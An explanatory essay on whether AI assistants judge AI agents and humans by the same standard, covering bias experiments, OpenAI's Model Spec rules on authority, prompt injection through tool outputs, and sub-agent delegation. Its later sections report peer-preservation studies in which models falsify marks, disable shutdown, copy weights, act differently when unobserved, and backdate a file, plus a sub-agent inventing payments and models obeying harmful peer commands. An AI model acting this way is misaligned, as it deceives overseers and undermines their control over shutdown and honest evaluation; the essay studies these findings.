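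A model's stated preferences can also differ from its choices. In mid-2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music (*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, 2026). On a scale from 1 to 100, the models rated the human higher by an average of 5 to 31 points.

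The researchers then gave the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Each model had to bet an imaginary $100 on one of them. The human and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that always chose the better one would choose the algorithm half the time. Instead, the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. When both predictors were algorithms, the models had no consistent preference, which suggests the words "human" and "algorithm" caused the difference.

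Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The average gap in trust ratings was close to zero for five of them, and GPT-5 slightly favoured algorithms. The newer models were also much better at betting on the stronger predictor. They still seemed to lean towards algorithms, but the evidence was borderline. The stated preference for human experts had largely disappeared in about 18 months, so a bias in one generation of models may not exist in the next.

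A model's trust also depends on its training data. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on made-up news articles, research papers and forum posts about people who use AI assistants. They trained some copies on texts saying that users mostly want to help others, and other copies on texts saying that users mostly want to exploit others. All the copies then played the trust game.

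The copies trained on documents about exploitative users became especially distrustful of people. They sent an average of $0.08 to a person who had returned very little in ten earlier exchanges, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. They sent $7.30 to a person with a generous record, but only $3.70 if the researchers added that the person used an AI assistant. They also expected less money back from AI agents than the copies trained on documents about helpful users did.

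Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with a second model, OLMo, and not every result held. Like Qwen3-32B, OLMo sent more money to an unreliable device than to an unreliable person after training on exploitative users. But copies of OLMo trained on helpful users sent the unreliable device even more than those trained on exploitative users did ($6.50 against $3.50), whereas copies of Qwen3-32B trained on helpful users sent it less. Still, documents about exploitative users shifted Qwen3-32B's beliefs even when they were only 1% of the training text. A developer could therefore unintentionally change how an assistant treats humans and AI agents by including a few more news stories about fraud.

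Buyl and colleagues found that language models did not necessarily trust another language model more than another user.

### Labels and writing style

An assistant often has to judge writing, such as a colleague's explanation for changing some dates. It might be influenced by who it thinks wrote the explanation or by how the explanation is written.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether labeling a statement's author changes how much language models agree with it. They had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, including pandemic lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement, once with no author given and nine times with different labels, such as "a person", "an LLM" or "a person from China".

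Overall, the models agreed slightly less with statements labeled "an LLM" than with those labeled "a person", but the effects were tiny. Compared with no label, the LLM label lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. The person label also lowered agreement for these three models. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed more with statements with either label, by 0.6 points for "an LLM" and 0.67 for "a person".

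By comparison, the label "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.18 points. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", because the model predicted that a Chinese person would hold a different view. So an author's nationality could affect these models' judgments far more than whether the author was human.

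These experiments measured agreement, not trust, and people can agree with a statement without trusting its source. Language models wrote all the statements, so the "person" labels were false.

Without labels, the preference can reverse. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2024) had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a human and one by a model. The models tended to prefer the one written by a model. The researchers warn that AI agents with economic power could discriminate against humans in general. For instance, if customers shop through AI agents, a shop owner who writes their own product descriptions could lose sales to a competitor who uses a chatbot.

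*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analyzes data from the same research. All five models tested preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human-written ones, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time. The five models are now old, so newer ones may choose differently.

Żatuchin tested whether the models favoured their own writing. GPT-4 might often pick GPT-4's descriptions just because every model likes them, or because GPT-4 likes model-written text in general. After allowing for both, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The model that wrote a set of descriptions liked it more than any other model did in only 4 of 15 cases, and with five models we would expect about 3 by chance. The study could probably have detected a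 preference of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one might still exist.

Żatuchin also discusses a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which the preference for a model's own text was much larger, at 14.8 points. Models answered questions using two passages, one of which a model had written. A model's own passage is likely to match the answer the model would have given anyway, so the model may have preferred the passage for that reason. In the product experiment, by contrast, both descriptions used the same facts.

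An assistant may therefore favor an AI agent without any loyalty to AI. Suppose the clerk explains the new dates in two hurried lines, while the agent writes three clear paragraphs. The assistant may find the agent more convincing even if both give the same reason. It could reduce this bias by rewriting both explanations in the same style before comparing them. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and colleagues in which such rewriting reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

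### Why the results point in different directions

GPT-4 blamed machines more than humans, most models in the 2024 trust games sent less money to AI agents, and several models preferred text by other models. These results are compatible because blame, trust and preferences in writing are different things.

Someone might not blame an agent for misreading its instructions but still not trust it with next week's figures, because blame is about a past act and trust is a prediction. Taste in writing doesn't need to involve the author. In the experiments on product descriptions, nobody told the models which description a human had written, so they may have been responding only to the prose.

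Results can differ even within one of these categories. The 2024 models in the study by Bo and colleagues trusted humans more when asked for a rating, but algorithms more when asked for a bet. A finding that models "trust humans more" is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the researchers measured trust.

Another difficulty is that in the trust games with language models, "an AI agent" was often just a few words in the prompt, with no actual agent that could return the money or be worse off. Those words may have made the model think of a clumsy customer-service bot or a robot from a film. A real colleague has a record, sends messages and can answer questions, and if it is an AI agent, it may run on the same model as the assistant.

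This extra information can matter much more than the label. When shown ten past predictions, the newer models in the study by Bo and colleagues usually bet on the better predictor. A label probably matters most when an assistant knows almost nothing else, such as when a stranger first messages it.

A real relationship could also create a bias that experiments with labels can't rule out. A model might treat the words "AI agent" and "human" alike in a questionnaire and still practise peer-preservation, which means disobeying its instructions in order to stop people from shutting down another model.

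### What a bias can show about the right standard

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 cases of altered accounts. Each case has two versions, identical except that a clerk made the changes in one and an AI agent made them in the other. The assistant decides that the clerk falsified the records in 540 cases and that the agent did in 620. Replacing the clerk with an agent must have changed the verdict in at least 80 cases.

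The developer still doesn't know which verdicts are right. The assistant may be too harsh on agents, too lenient on clerks or wrong about both. Making the two numbers equal wouldn't solve this, because the assistant could give the same wrong verdict to both. Somebody has to check a delivery note to find out whether a date is false.

The fact that most people blame AI agents more also doesn't show that AI agents deserve more blame. The same reasoning would imply that Chinese people's statements deserve less agreement because DeepSeek Reasoner agreed less with "a person from China", and we should reject both arguments.

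Meier and colleagues found that people blamed humans and machines alike for breaking norms, which may encourage supporters of the same-standard view. But people could also be wrong to treat them alike, perhaps because they overestimate how much control machines have over their actions.

Sometimes there may be a good reason for the difference. Chu and colleagues suggest that harsher judgments of driverless cars might reflect reasonable doubts about a new technology or a higher standard for machines that lack human limits, or might usefully push manufacturers to improve. A higher standard is compatible with the same-standard view. We expect more of a professional driver than of a learner because a professional can avoid more accidents. If a driverless car can see in every direction and never gets tired, we can expect more of it for the same reason.

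Researchers could test this explanation by telling participants what each driver could see and how fast each could react. If people then blamed the human and the machine equally, the original difference in blame probably came from assumptions about ability. If they still blamed the machine more, they would have to be relying on something else, such as a dislike of machines or a belief that someone should always be in charge of a car. We could then ask whether that reason justifies the extra blame.

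People's judgments tell us more about a norm when the norm depends on what others expect. If people think an even split is the most appropriate offer whether or not a language model is involved, an agent that bargains more aggressively may surprise the person it represents and anger the other side. The agent therefore has a reason to follow the usual norm unless its principal tells it otherwise. The norm against false records depends less on expectations, because a bank that lends money based on false sales figures is worse off even if everyone expected AI agents to cheat.

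Evidence of a bias can also oblige someone to explain it. If an assistant condemns an agent for an edit but excuses a clerk for the same edit, its developer should be able to name a relevant difference, such as that only the agent had been told not to change dates.

A practical way to limit the bias is to hide the label until it is relevant, as universities do when they mark exams without students' names. The assistant could compare the invoices with the delivery notes before looking up who edited them. It would need to know who made the edits only afterwards, to work out why the dates changed and whom to ask.

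## When should an assistant refuse another AI agent?

If the bookkeeping agent that changed the invoice dates asks the assistant to finish the reconciliation using those dates, the assistant has two separate reasons to refuse. The agent has no authority over the assistant, so the assistant doesn't have to do what it asks. Using false dates would also mislead the bank, which would be wrong whoever asked for it.

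Either ground is enough to refuse in this case. In other cases only one applies, and the assistant needs to know which, because approval from the right person can resolve a lack of authority but doesn't justify a wrong act.

### Authority and wrongness

Suppose the agent asks the assistant to move the April invoices into a new folder. Moving files isn't wrong in itself, but other people may rely on finding them where they are, and the agent has no authority over that. The assistant should therefore not move them on the agent's request alone. It should move them if the finance manager asks, but not if a warehouse clerk does, because the clerk has no authority over the folder either. The answer depends on the requester's position in the firm, and a human and an AI agent can have the same position.

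Now suppose the clerk, the finance manager and the owner of the firm each ask the assistant to use the false dates. Whoever asks, the bank would lend money on false figures. The owner can decide almost everything about the accounts, including who keeps them and which software they use, but has no authority to deceive the bank. The owner's request is therefore no better than the clerk's.

To decide whether an act is wrong whoever asks, we have to describe it fully, including who would receive the information and who has consented. It is wrong to give a stranger a customer's home address but fine to give it to the customer, because only the first act reveals something private. The customer is entitled to their own data, even though they can't give the assistant orders about the invoice folder. Once the act is fully described, an order from someone more senior doesn't change whether it is wrong.

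The two grounds also call for different replies. If the agent lacks authority to move the files, the assistant can say that the move needs the finance manager's approval, which the agent can then get. Giving the same reply about the false dates would suggest that approval would make them acceptable. The opposite mistake is to accuse a colleague of wrongdoing when they have only asked for something outside their job.

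An assistant can help another AI agent that has no authority over it. People at work do things for colleagues who can't order them to, and an assistant can send a peer agent last month's exchange rates if its principal would be happy for it to do so. The assistant learns from the request what the peer wants, but its reason to help has to come from its principal's goals or instructions.

AI agents can have authority if someone gives it to them. For example, a finance manager might tell an assistant to follow a bookkeeping agent's instructions about which invoices to process first. If the assistant ignored those instructions because they came from an AI, it would be disobeying the manager. But the manager can't give an agent more authority than the manager has. A manager who may approve payments only up to $10,000 can't authorize an agent to approve a payment of $50,000.

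A firm might also decide that only humans may approve large payments. This may be a different standard for AI agents, or the firm could have a more general reason, such as wanting to be able to question and sanction every approver afterwards. That would also be a reason to exclude a temporary worker who is about to leave. In either case, the assistant should follow the rule, because the firm is entitled to decide who acts on its behalf.

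### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI (2025) sets out detailed rules about authority in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 ranks instructions in six levels, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation, including OpenAI itself.
2. System: other rules from OpenAI, which it can vary between products or for users of different ages.
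3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User: instructions from whoever uses the application.
5. Guideline: defaults that the context can override. If a user asks for a realistic pirate, for example, the model may swear.
6. No authority: the output of tools, quoted text, images, and the model's own earlier messages.

OpenAI has since replaced this version. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announces a reorganisation around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

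The model first collects every instruction that may apply, both from the Spec and from the ordinary text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake.

Suppose the developer of an accounting application has told the assistant to record each sale on its delivery date. The user, a finance manager, asks for the April reconciliation. The assistant opens the ledger and finds a note from the bookkeeping agent that says, "Use the March dates for these invoices." The assistant still uses the delivery dates, because the note reached it through a tool and so doesn't count as an instruction.

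If the manager had written "follow the agent's notes about dates", the note would carry some of the manager's authority. The developer's rule would still override it, because developers outrank users. If the developer had told the assistant to use false dates to get a loan, the assistant should still refuse, this time because the root rules are meant to stop models from breaking the law.

### Why text from tools has no authority

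The case for giving tool outputs and quoted text no authority is that otherwise anyone who could get text in front of the assistant could command it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a summary of an article that ends with a planted instruction to forward emails that mention social security numbers. The model should write the summary, mention the odd instruction and ask whether the user wants it carried out.

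OpenAI's rule doesn't distinguish between human and AI authors. If the assistant finds an email in the firm's inbox in which a human supplier demands payment today, the email has no more authority than a message from the supplier's agent. The model's own earlier messages have no authority either, so another copy of the model can't claim authority by pointing out that they are the same model. The rule therefore fits the same-standard view, because it depends on whether someone with authority gave or adopted the instruction.

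The rule would be impractical without exceptions. When an assistant runs a program and the output says it needs a file in a different format, the assistant should usually convert the file. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that the October 2025 version lets models treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. A request from a peer agent could qualify too. If the user asked the assistant to plan a meeting with someone whose agent manages their calendar, and that agent asks which afternoons the user is free, the assistant should answer but shouldn't send the rest of the user's calendar.

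The application decides whether a message counts as coming from a tool, a user or a developer, and the assistant has to accept that label, which is a weakness. In software built on OpenAI's models, the assistant may not be able to tell whether there is a human user. If a developer connects two agents and passes everything the first one writes to the second as a user message, the first agent gets a user's authority, perhaps without anybody having decided that it should. A careful developer would pass on the human's request as a user message and label the first agent's comments as quoted text.

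The levels also affect who can expect help by default. The October 2025 version tells models to assume that users mean well and to "never refuse a request unless required to do so by the chain of command". A user can therefore expect help unless there is a reason against it. Neither a peer agent nor a human stranger who emails the assistant can expect this, because their requests have no authority of their own.

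### What no user or developer can approve

OpenAI's rules against wrong acts are narrower than everyday morality. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the rules that users and developers can't override "hard rules". These are mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophes or direct physical harm, breaking the law, or undermining the chain of command. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, but it should usually agree to make fun of a user who asks for it, because the rule against abuse is only a default.

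The company's main reason is that it doesn't want to decide moral questions for everyone. If it trained models to obey only the instructions they considered good for society, it would have to decide what is good across a huge range of subjects. It would rather set a few fixed limits and leave the rest to developers and users.

This leaves open what the assistant should do when a request is wrong but legal. Suppose the finance manager asks for a chart for a staff presentation, with an axis that makes a 2% rise in sales look like a boom. The chart may break no law and endanger nobody. The October 2025 version compares the model to a "conscientious employee", who can object politely but should respect the user's final decision. Someone who thinks it is wrong to mislead people, no matter who asks, would want the assistant to refuse. OpenAI could answer that a model which refused everything it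 found slightly dishonest would often be mistaken, and that the same mistakes would affect millions of people.

The disagreement matters less when the request comes from a peer agent. If the bookkeeping agent asks for the misleading chart, the assistant doesn't have to weigh the agent's freedom to make its own choices. The assistant can decline because nobody with authority wants the chart, and it can ask the manager if it isn't sure.

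### Keeping sub-agents within the agreed scope

When an assistant hands work to a sub-agent, the assistant gives instructions instead of receiving them, and the question is how much it may let the sub-agent do.

The October 2025 version of the Spec requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of what the assistant may do on its own, which OpenAI calls the scope of autonomy. This scope covers which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it has to stop and ask. In its release notes, OpenAI compares this to a consultant's written agreement with a client. The scope must include a time after which the assistant stops working until the user confirms a new one. The assistant also needs explicit authorisation for a list of high-risk activities, which includes creating sub-agents, hacking and deception.

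If the assistant delegates, it must make sure that its sub-agents, and any sub-agents they create, work within the same scope. They also have to respect later changes, including an order to stop.

OpenAI illustrates a scope with a business trip to London. The assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and the user agrees and lets it use two sub-agents, one for flights and one for the hotel and taxis. If each sub-agent treated the $4,000 as its own, the trip could cost $8,000, so the assistant must treat the budget as a shared limit. If the flights cost $2,700, the other sub-agent has $1,300 left.

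The hotel sub-agent may then ask for another $400 to book a room at a better hotel next to the meeting. Even if the assistant agrees that the user would be better off there, it has to refuse or ask the user, because the Spec allows no exceptions for actions that seem to be in the user's interest.

Without this rule, an assistant could get round almost any limit by handing the forbidden part of a task to someone else. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version adds a note that models should not get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. It also changes the rule about controlling side effects from a root rule to a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this change but mentions that, according to Anthropic's model Opus, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. The older version counted delegation as a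 side effect because a sub-agent may have further effects of its own.

The delegation rule also covers "third parties", which presumably includes humans. If the assistant hires a human travel agent for the London trip, the travel agent has the same $4,000 and the same deadline. Only the way the assistant enforces these limits differs. It can give a sub-agent a payment card that stops working at $1,300, and can end the sub-agent's work immediately if the user cancels. It can give the travel agent a written limit, but it can't make sure they read a message sent at midnight.

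OpenAI is stricter here than many employers are with people. A secretary who spends $20 over the budget to avoid a six-hour layover will probably be thanked. The secretary may have worked for the same person for years and can judge what that person would want, while an assistant may know only what is in the conversation. An assistant that has long worked for one user might deserve similar freedom, and under the Spec the user can grant it by agreeing to a wider scope.

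### Do models follow these rules?

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they don't always follow it. In tests that OpenAI designed to cover the whole document, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. OpenAI has released several stronger models since. The tests also cover things like tone, so the overall figures don't show how well a model deals with other agents.

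A 2025 security study found that some language models carried out harmful commands from peer agents after refusing the same commands from humans. The models should have been at least as ready to refuse the peers, because the commands were just as harmful and a peer has less authority than a user. One possible explanation is that developers had trained those models to refuse mainly in conversations with people, so the models treated a request from another program as a routine part of the job.

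A developer can test how an assistant treats other agents by sending it the same harmful request from a user, a peer agent and a human stranger. The assistant should refuse all three. The developer should then repeat the test with a harmless request that requires authority, such as moving a folder. The assistant should agree if the user asks, but check first if the peer agent or the stranger does. The second test is needed because an assistant that refused everything from other agents would pass the first, even though it would be useless for working with them.

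### A peer agent asks for customer data

Suppose a delivery company's agent asks a shop's AI assistant for the names, addresses, phone numbers and past purchases of the shop's 400 customers, so that it can plan this week's routes. The shop has 60 parcels going out this week.

The delivery company's agent can't order the assistant to share anything. But the shop hired the company to deliver its parcels, which the company can't do without addresses. If the shop's instructions allow the assistant to arrange deliveries, the assistant has good reason to send 60 names and addresses, and phone numbers too if drivers need to call ahead. It has no reason to send the other 340 customers' details or anybody's past purchases.

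Before sending the 60 addresses, the assistant should check that the agent really works for the delivery company. Under the October 2025 version of the Spec, models should consider how trustworthy the other party is and whether it is asking for information that the task doesn't require. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether they qualify for a tax credit, and a website offers an instant answer if the model puts the user's social security number and income into a web address. The model should keep looking for a safer source, even though the user gave it both numbers.

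The shop owner's permission could change the answer about past purchases. If the owner had agreed to share them so that the delivery company could estimate how heavy future parcels will be, the customers had consented, and the law allowed it, the assistant could send them. But if the agent said it wanted the list to sell to fraudsters, the owner's approval wouldn't justify sending it, because doing so would hurt the customers. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version's description of what root rules are for puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information.

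If the other party were a human dispatcher, the assistant should send the same 60 addresses and hold back the same purchases. It might check the dispatcher's identity by phoning the company, and the agent's identity by verifying a digital credential. It might also give the agent addresses one route at a time, in case someone has hijacked it with a planted instruction. Similar caution would be justified if a human dispatcher had just opened a suspicious attachment.

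The assistant should treat an agent that claims to act for a customer as it would treat a human who made the same claim. Suppose an agent says that Maria sent it to get her order history. Maria is entitled to her own data, so she loses something if the assistant refuses without a good reason. But the agent isn't Maria, so the assistant should ask for evidence that she sent it.

### A sub-agent returns work it obtained by cheating

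Suppose the finance manager asks the assistant to match 300 invoices to payments in the bank records. The assistant gives the job to a sub-agent and says it expects at most five invoices to remain unmatched. The sub-agent reports that only three are unmatched. The log shows that it found real payments for 277 invoices and invented payments for another 20.

When the sub-agent hands in the work as finished, it is implicitly asking the assistant to pass the invented payments on to the manager. The assistant should refuse, because 23 invoices are actually unmatched and the manager would believe that customers had paid when they may not have.

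The sub-agent also went beyond its scope, since nobody had allowed it to create payment records. But an agent can go beyond its scope without cheating. Suppose the sub-agent had instead found the missing payments by spending $30 on a database it had no permission to buy. The assistant should tell the manager about the $30, and the manager could accept the cost and use the results. The manager couldn't do the same with the 20 invented payments, because accepting them wouldn't make them real.

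The assistant may be able to keep the 277 genuine matches after checking them against the bank's own records. It should also reconsider its instructions, because a new sub-agent given the same target of five may cheat too. A sub-agent asked to list every unmatched invoice and the likely reason would have nothing to gain from inventing payments. Even if the assistant fixes everything, it should tell the manager what happened, because it was responsible for keeping the sub-agent within the agreed scope. Telling the manager also fits the October 2026 version, which, according to Mowshowitz, asks models to flag evidence of misalignment.

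If the work came from a human freelancer, the assistant should reject the invented payments for the same reason. Like the clerk, the freelancer should have a chance to explain, and may also have a claim to be paid for the 277 honest matches. The manager, not the assistant, should decide whether to cut off the freelancer's pay, but the assistant can withdraw a sub-agent's access to the ledger at once if the assistant's scope allows it.

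The time needed to start again also differs. A new sub-agent might redo all 300 invoices in a few minutes, so the assistant has little reason to rely on anything from the first attempt. If the freelancer spent three days on the job, it makes more sense to check the 277 matches and redo only the rest. This difference in treatment would disappear if a human could do the job just as quickly.

### An opposing agent lies in a negotiation

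Suppose an assistant is buying 200 chairs for its firm. The seller's agent asks for $92 each and says another buyer will take them all at that price unless the firm agrees by five o'clock. The assistant finds out that there is no other buyer and that the seller offered the same chairs to somebody else yesterday for $80 each, so believing the agent would have cost the firm $2,400.

The seller's agent had no authority to instruct the assistant, and everyone involved knows it works for the other side. It was trying to influence what the assistant believed, so the assistant should first stop relying on the agent's unsupported claims. The assistant can ask for proof of the other offer or reply that the firm will pay $80.

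The assistant doesn't have to refuse to buy the chairs. The seller was wrong to lie about another buyer, but buying from a seller who has lied isn't wrong in itself, and the firm may still want the chairs. If the price is good and the assistant can inspect the chairs before paying, it could go ahead. If it would have to take the seller's word for their quality, it has a good reason to decline, or at least to ask the finance manager first.

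Some requests from the seller's agent would be wrong to accept on any terms. The agent might offer the chairs at $75 instead of $80, saving the firm $1,000, if the assistant backdates the contract to last month so that the seller can report the sale in an earlier quarter. The assistant should refuse for the same reason it refused to use the altered dates in its own firm's accounts.

The assistant might also consider lying in return, for example by inventing a rival seller. The October 2025 version of the Spec forbids deception unless the applicable instructions explicitly authorise it, and the other side's lie doesn't authorise it. It is harder to decide whether the firm should be able to. Many negotiators accept some bluffing about how much they are willing to pay, but few accept false statements about the goods. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)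 reports that, under the heading of care in the October 2026 version, models should follow "relevant social and professional norms". That phrase might permit more in a trade where everybody bluffs about price than in a sale between neighbours. The assistant can avoid the problem by declining to reveal its limit, which isn't deception.

If a human salesperson told the same lie, the assistant should still check the claim, make the same counter-offer and refuse to backdate the contract. The main difference is what the assistant can infer from the lie. A salesperson who invents a rival buyer almost certainly knows there isn't one. An agent may have made the buyer up without intending to deceive, or the seller may have written the claim into the agent's instructions. The assistant can ask a person at the seller's company whether the rival offer exists. If that person repeats the claim, the firm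 has reason to distrust the seller as well as the agent. If they correct it and lower the price, the firm can probably do business with them, although it should still get the terms in writing.

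## Do AI agents go easier on each other when they work together?

Suppose the finance manager asks the assistant to mark 20 pieces of work by the bookkeeping agent. The firm's policy is to shut down any agent that scores below 80%, and this agent's work deserves 60%. The assistant and the agent have worked together well for a month. If the assistant reports 82%, the firm will keep an agent that makes too many mistakes, and the manager won't know that the assistant in effect made that decision.

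Experiments that only change a label can't show whether AI agents go easier on each other when they work together. Researchers have recently tested models that share a history, a workspace or a job with other agents. In several of these experiments, models protected other agents or copied their cheating. That would be a double standard only if the models treated humans in the same position differently, and most of the experiments had no human in that position.

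### Protecting a peer from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, ICML 2026) gave eight models jobs like the one above, and all eight showed some peer-preservation. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7).

In each of the six scenarios, the model works for a fictional company, and another agent will be shut down or deleted if the model does its job properly. In two scenarios, the model marks the other agent's financial results or its answers to questions, and an honest mark would be a fail. In a third, the model can also change the setting that makes the company shut down failing agents. In a fourth, the model has to carry out the shutdown itself, and the researchers tell it either that humans are watching or that nobody is.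 In the last two, the model has to clear a server that is about to close, and one of the files on it holds the other agent's weights.

The researchers measured how often models gave false marks, disabled the shutdown, obeyed only when humans seemed to be watching, or copied the weights to another server. Nobody asked the models to protect the other agent. Information about that agent came from a record of past dealings, which in the main version covered 47 rounds of games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. The trust score was 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

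Models protected even peers that had treated them badly, but they protected cooperative peers more, at rates of up to 99%. We can't infer from that maximum how a typical model behaves in a typical scenario.

The rate for false marks excludes those the model would probably have given even without a shutdown policy. If a model passes failing work in 15 of 100 runs when the company has no such policy, and in 60 of 100 when it does, the researchers would report a rate of 45%.

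Some models, especially the two Claude models, sometimes refused the task and called the shutdown unethical. The researchers counted these refusals separately. If the assistant tells the manager that it won't mark the agent's work, the manager can ask somebody else, but a manager who receives a false 82% has no reason to do so.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a partial replication on the forum LessWrong, tested five of the eight models. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Most of the results went in the same direction as in the original study. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, so Google may have changed the model in the meantime.

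The replicators also looked at Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. In 99% of the runs in which it misbehaved, the model noticed that it was going against its instructions and gave a reason for doing so. It is therefore unlikely to have misunderstood the job.

Ordinary training may change the form of the behaviour without reducing it. The replicators tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its training after it had learned to predict text. The combined rate of the four behaviours hardly changed (16.3%, 17.5%, then 15.1%). But the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while obeying only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who tested only for copied weights would have wrongly concluded that training had reduced the behaviour overall.

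The presence of a peer can also change how models treat their own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 make decisions that could lead to a shutdown. When the models judged themselves with no other agent in the scenario, GPT-4o acted to preserve itself 1% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 2%. With a peer present, the rates were 43% and 83%.

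That is a large effect, but the models were protecting themselves rather than being lenient towards the peer. The presence of another agent may have made them take the shutdown more seriously, or made the scenario seem more like a story about AI. Yang didn't test a human colleague, whose presence might have had the same effect. Yang also found that, of the four models, some overrode their instructions, some refused on moral grounds and some complied fully. A firm therefore can't assume that its own assistant will protect other agents just because GPT-4o or Gemini did something similar.

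### Would the models have protected a human?

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicated the original study and added a comparison with humans. The replicators kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee, whom the company would fire for a low score. Across the four models tested this way, the rates of misconduct on behalf of humans and AI agents didn't differ significantly.

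The models distinguished between human and AI subjects. A separate model read their reports and identified the subject as a person in at least 99.8% of the runs about humans and as an AI system in at least 95.7% of the runs about agents.

The experiment could have missed a small difference. The replicators generally ran each combination of model, scenario and history 50 times. With 50 runs about a human and 50 about an agent, and rates around 50%, a true difference would have to be about 28 percentage points for us to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Combining scenarios makes the comparison more sensitive, but these models could still favour agents or humans by a few points without anyone noticing. The experiment is better evidence against a strong loyalty to AI in particular than against a slight preference.

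Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) proposes two explanations that fit this result. Models may have absorbed human instincts about loyalty and survival from their training data, or they may have extended their training against causing harm to deleting a useful AI partner. Under either explanation, we would expect models to protect human colleagues too, since most human writing about loyalty is about humans and firing someone is a more familiar harm than deleting a file.

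If the models protect both alike, they are applying one standard and applying it badly, since the manager asked for an honest mark.

The mark should describe the work, even when the assistant thinks dismissal or deletion is too harsh. The assistant can report 60% and state that objection alongside it. Supporters of the different-standard view could argue that equal protection is a mistake, because a fired employee loses an income, while nobody knows whether a deleted agent loses anything that matters to it. The replicators similarly worry that models may attribute too much moral standing to other agents. These concerns apply to what the firm should do with a failing colleague, not to the mark.

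*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, by the same group as the original study, also tests a direct conflict between an agent and a human. A model has to clear a server and has room to save only one of two large files. One holds the weights of an AI peer, and the other holds a human partner's research data or her visa and tax documents. The model has a trust score of 9.5 with both the peer and the human.

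In some runs, models avoided the choice by moving company files to make room for both. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer transactions that the company had to keep under record-keeping rules. It apparently risked harming the company, and perhaps its customers, to avoid disappointing a partner.

This design can't establish a double standard, because the losses aren't equal. Losing the weights may end the AI peer permanently, while the human partner loses some data or has to replace some documents. A model that saved the weights might only be preventing the loss it judged greater. A fairer comparison could use two files of project data, one belonging to the agent and the other to the human.

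### Are the models playing a role?

Some critics think these results come from how the researchers set up the scenarios. Critics quoted by Axios suggested that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation, according to anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*. Yujin Potter replied on X that the researchers "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation".

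Dawn Song, who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned peer-preservation. That rules out the simplest explanation, that the models were following instructions. But a prompt can suggest a role without giving an order. In the main version, a model assigned to tidy up a server reads a file, irrelevant to the job, about how well another agent treated it over 47 rounds of games. In a story, a detail like that would turn out to matter, and a model trained on stories may act as if it matters here too.

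The scenarios also ruled out the most sensible option, which was to ask first. The standard prompt told models that they couldn't ask for clarification and didn't need permission. An employee who found a colleague's only copy of something on a server would usually send a message before deleting it.

*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes two runs that show how much the interpretation can vary. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI, a commercial tool for running agents, instead of the researchers' own software. In one, the company's notice limited the move to files updated in 2025 or later, and the other agent's weights dated from 2024. Gemini changed the file's date to 2026 and moved it. It then told the user that it had changed the date because of its cooperative relationship with the other agent.

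This resembles the bookkeeping agent's edits to the invoices, since in both cases an agent changed a date to satisfy a rule. But Gemini reported the change, so the user could undo it.

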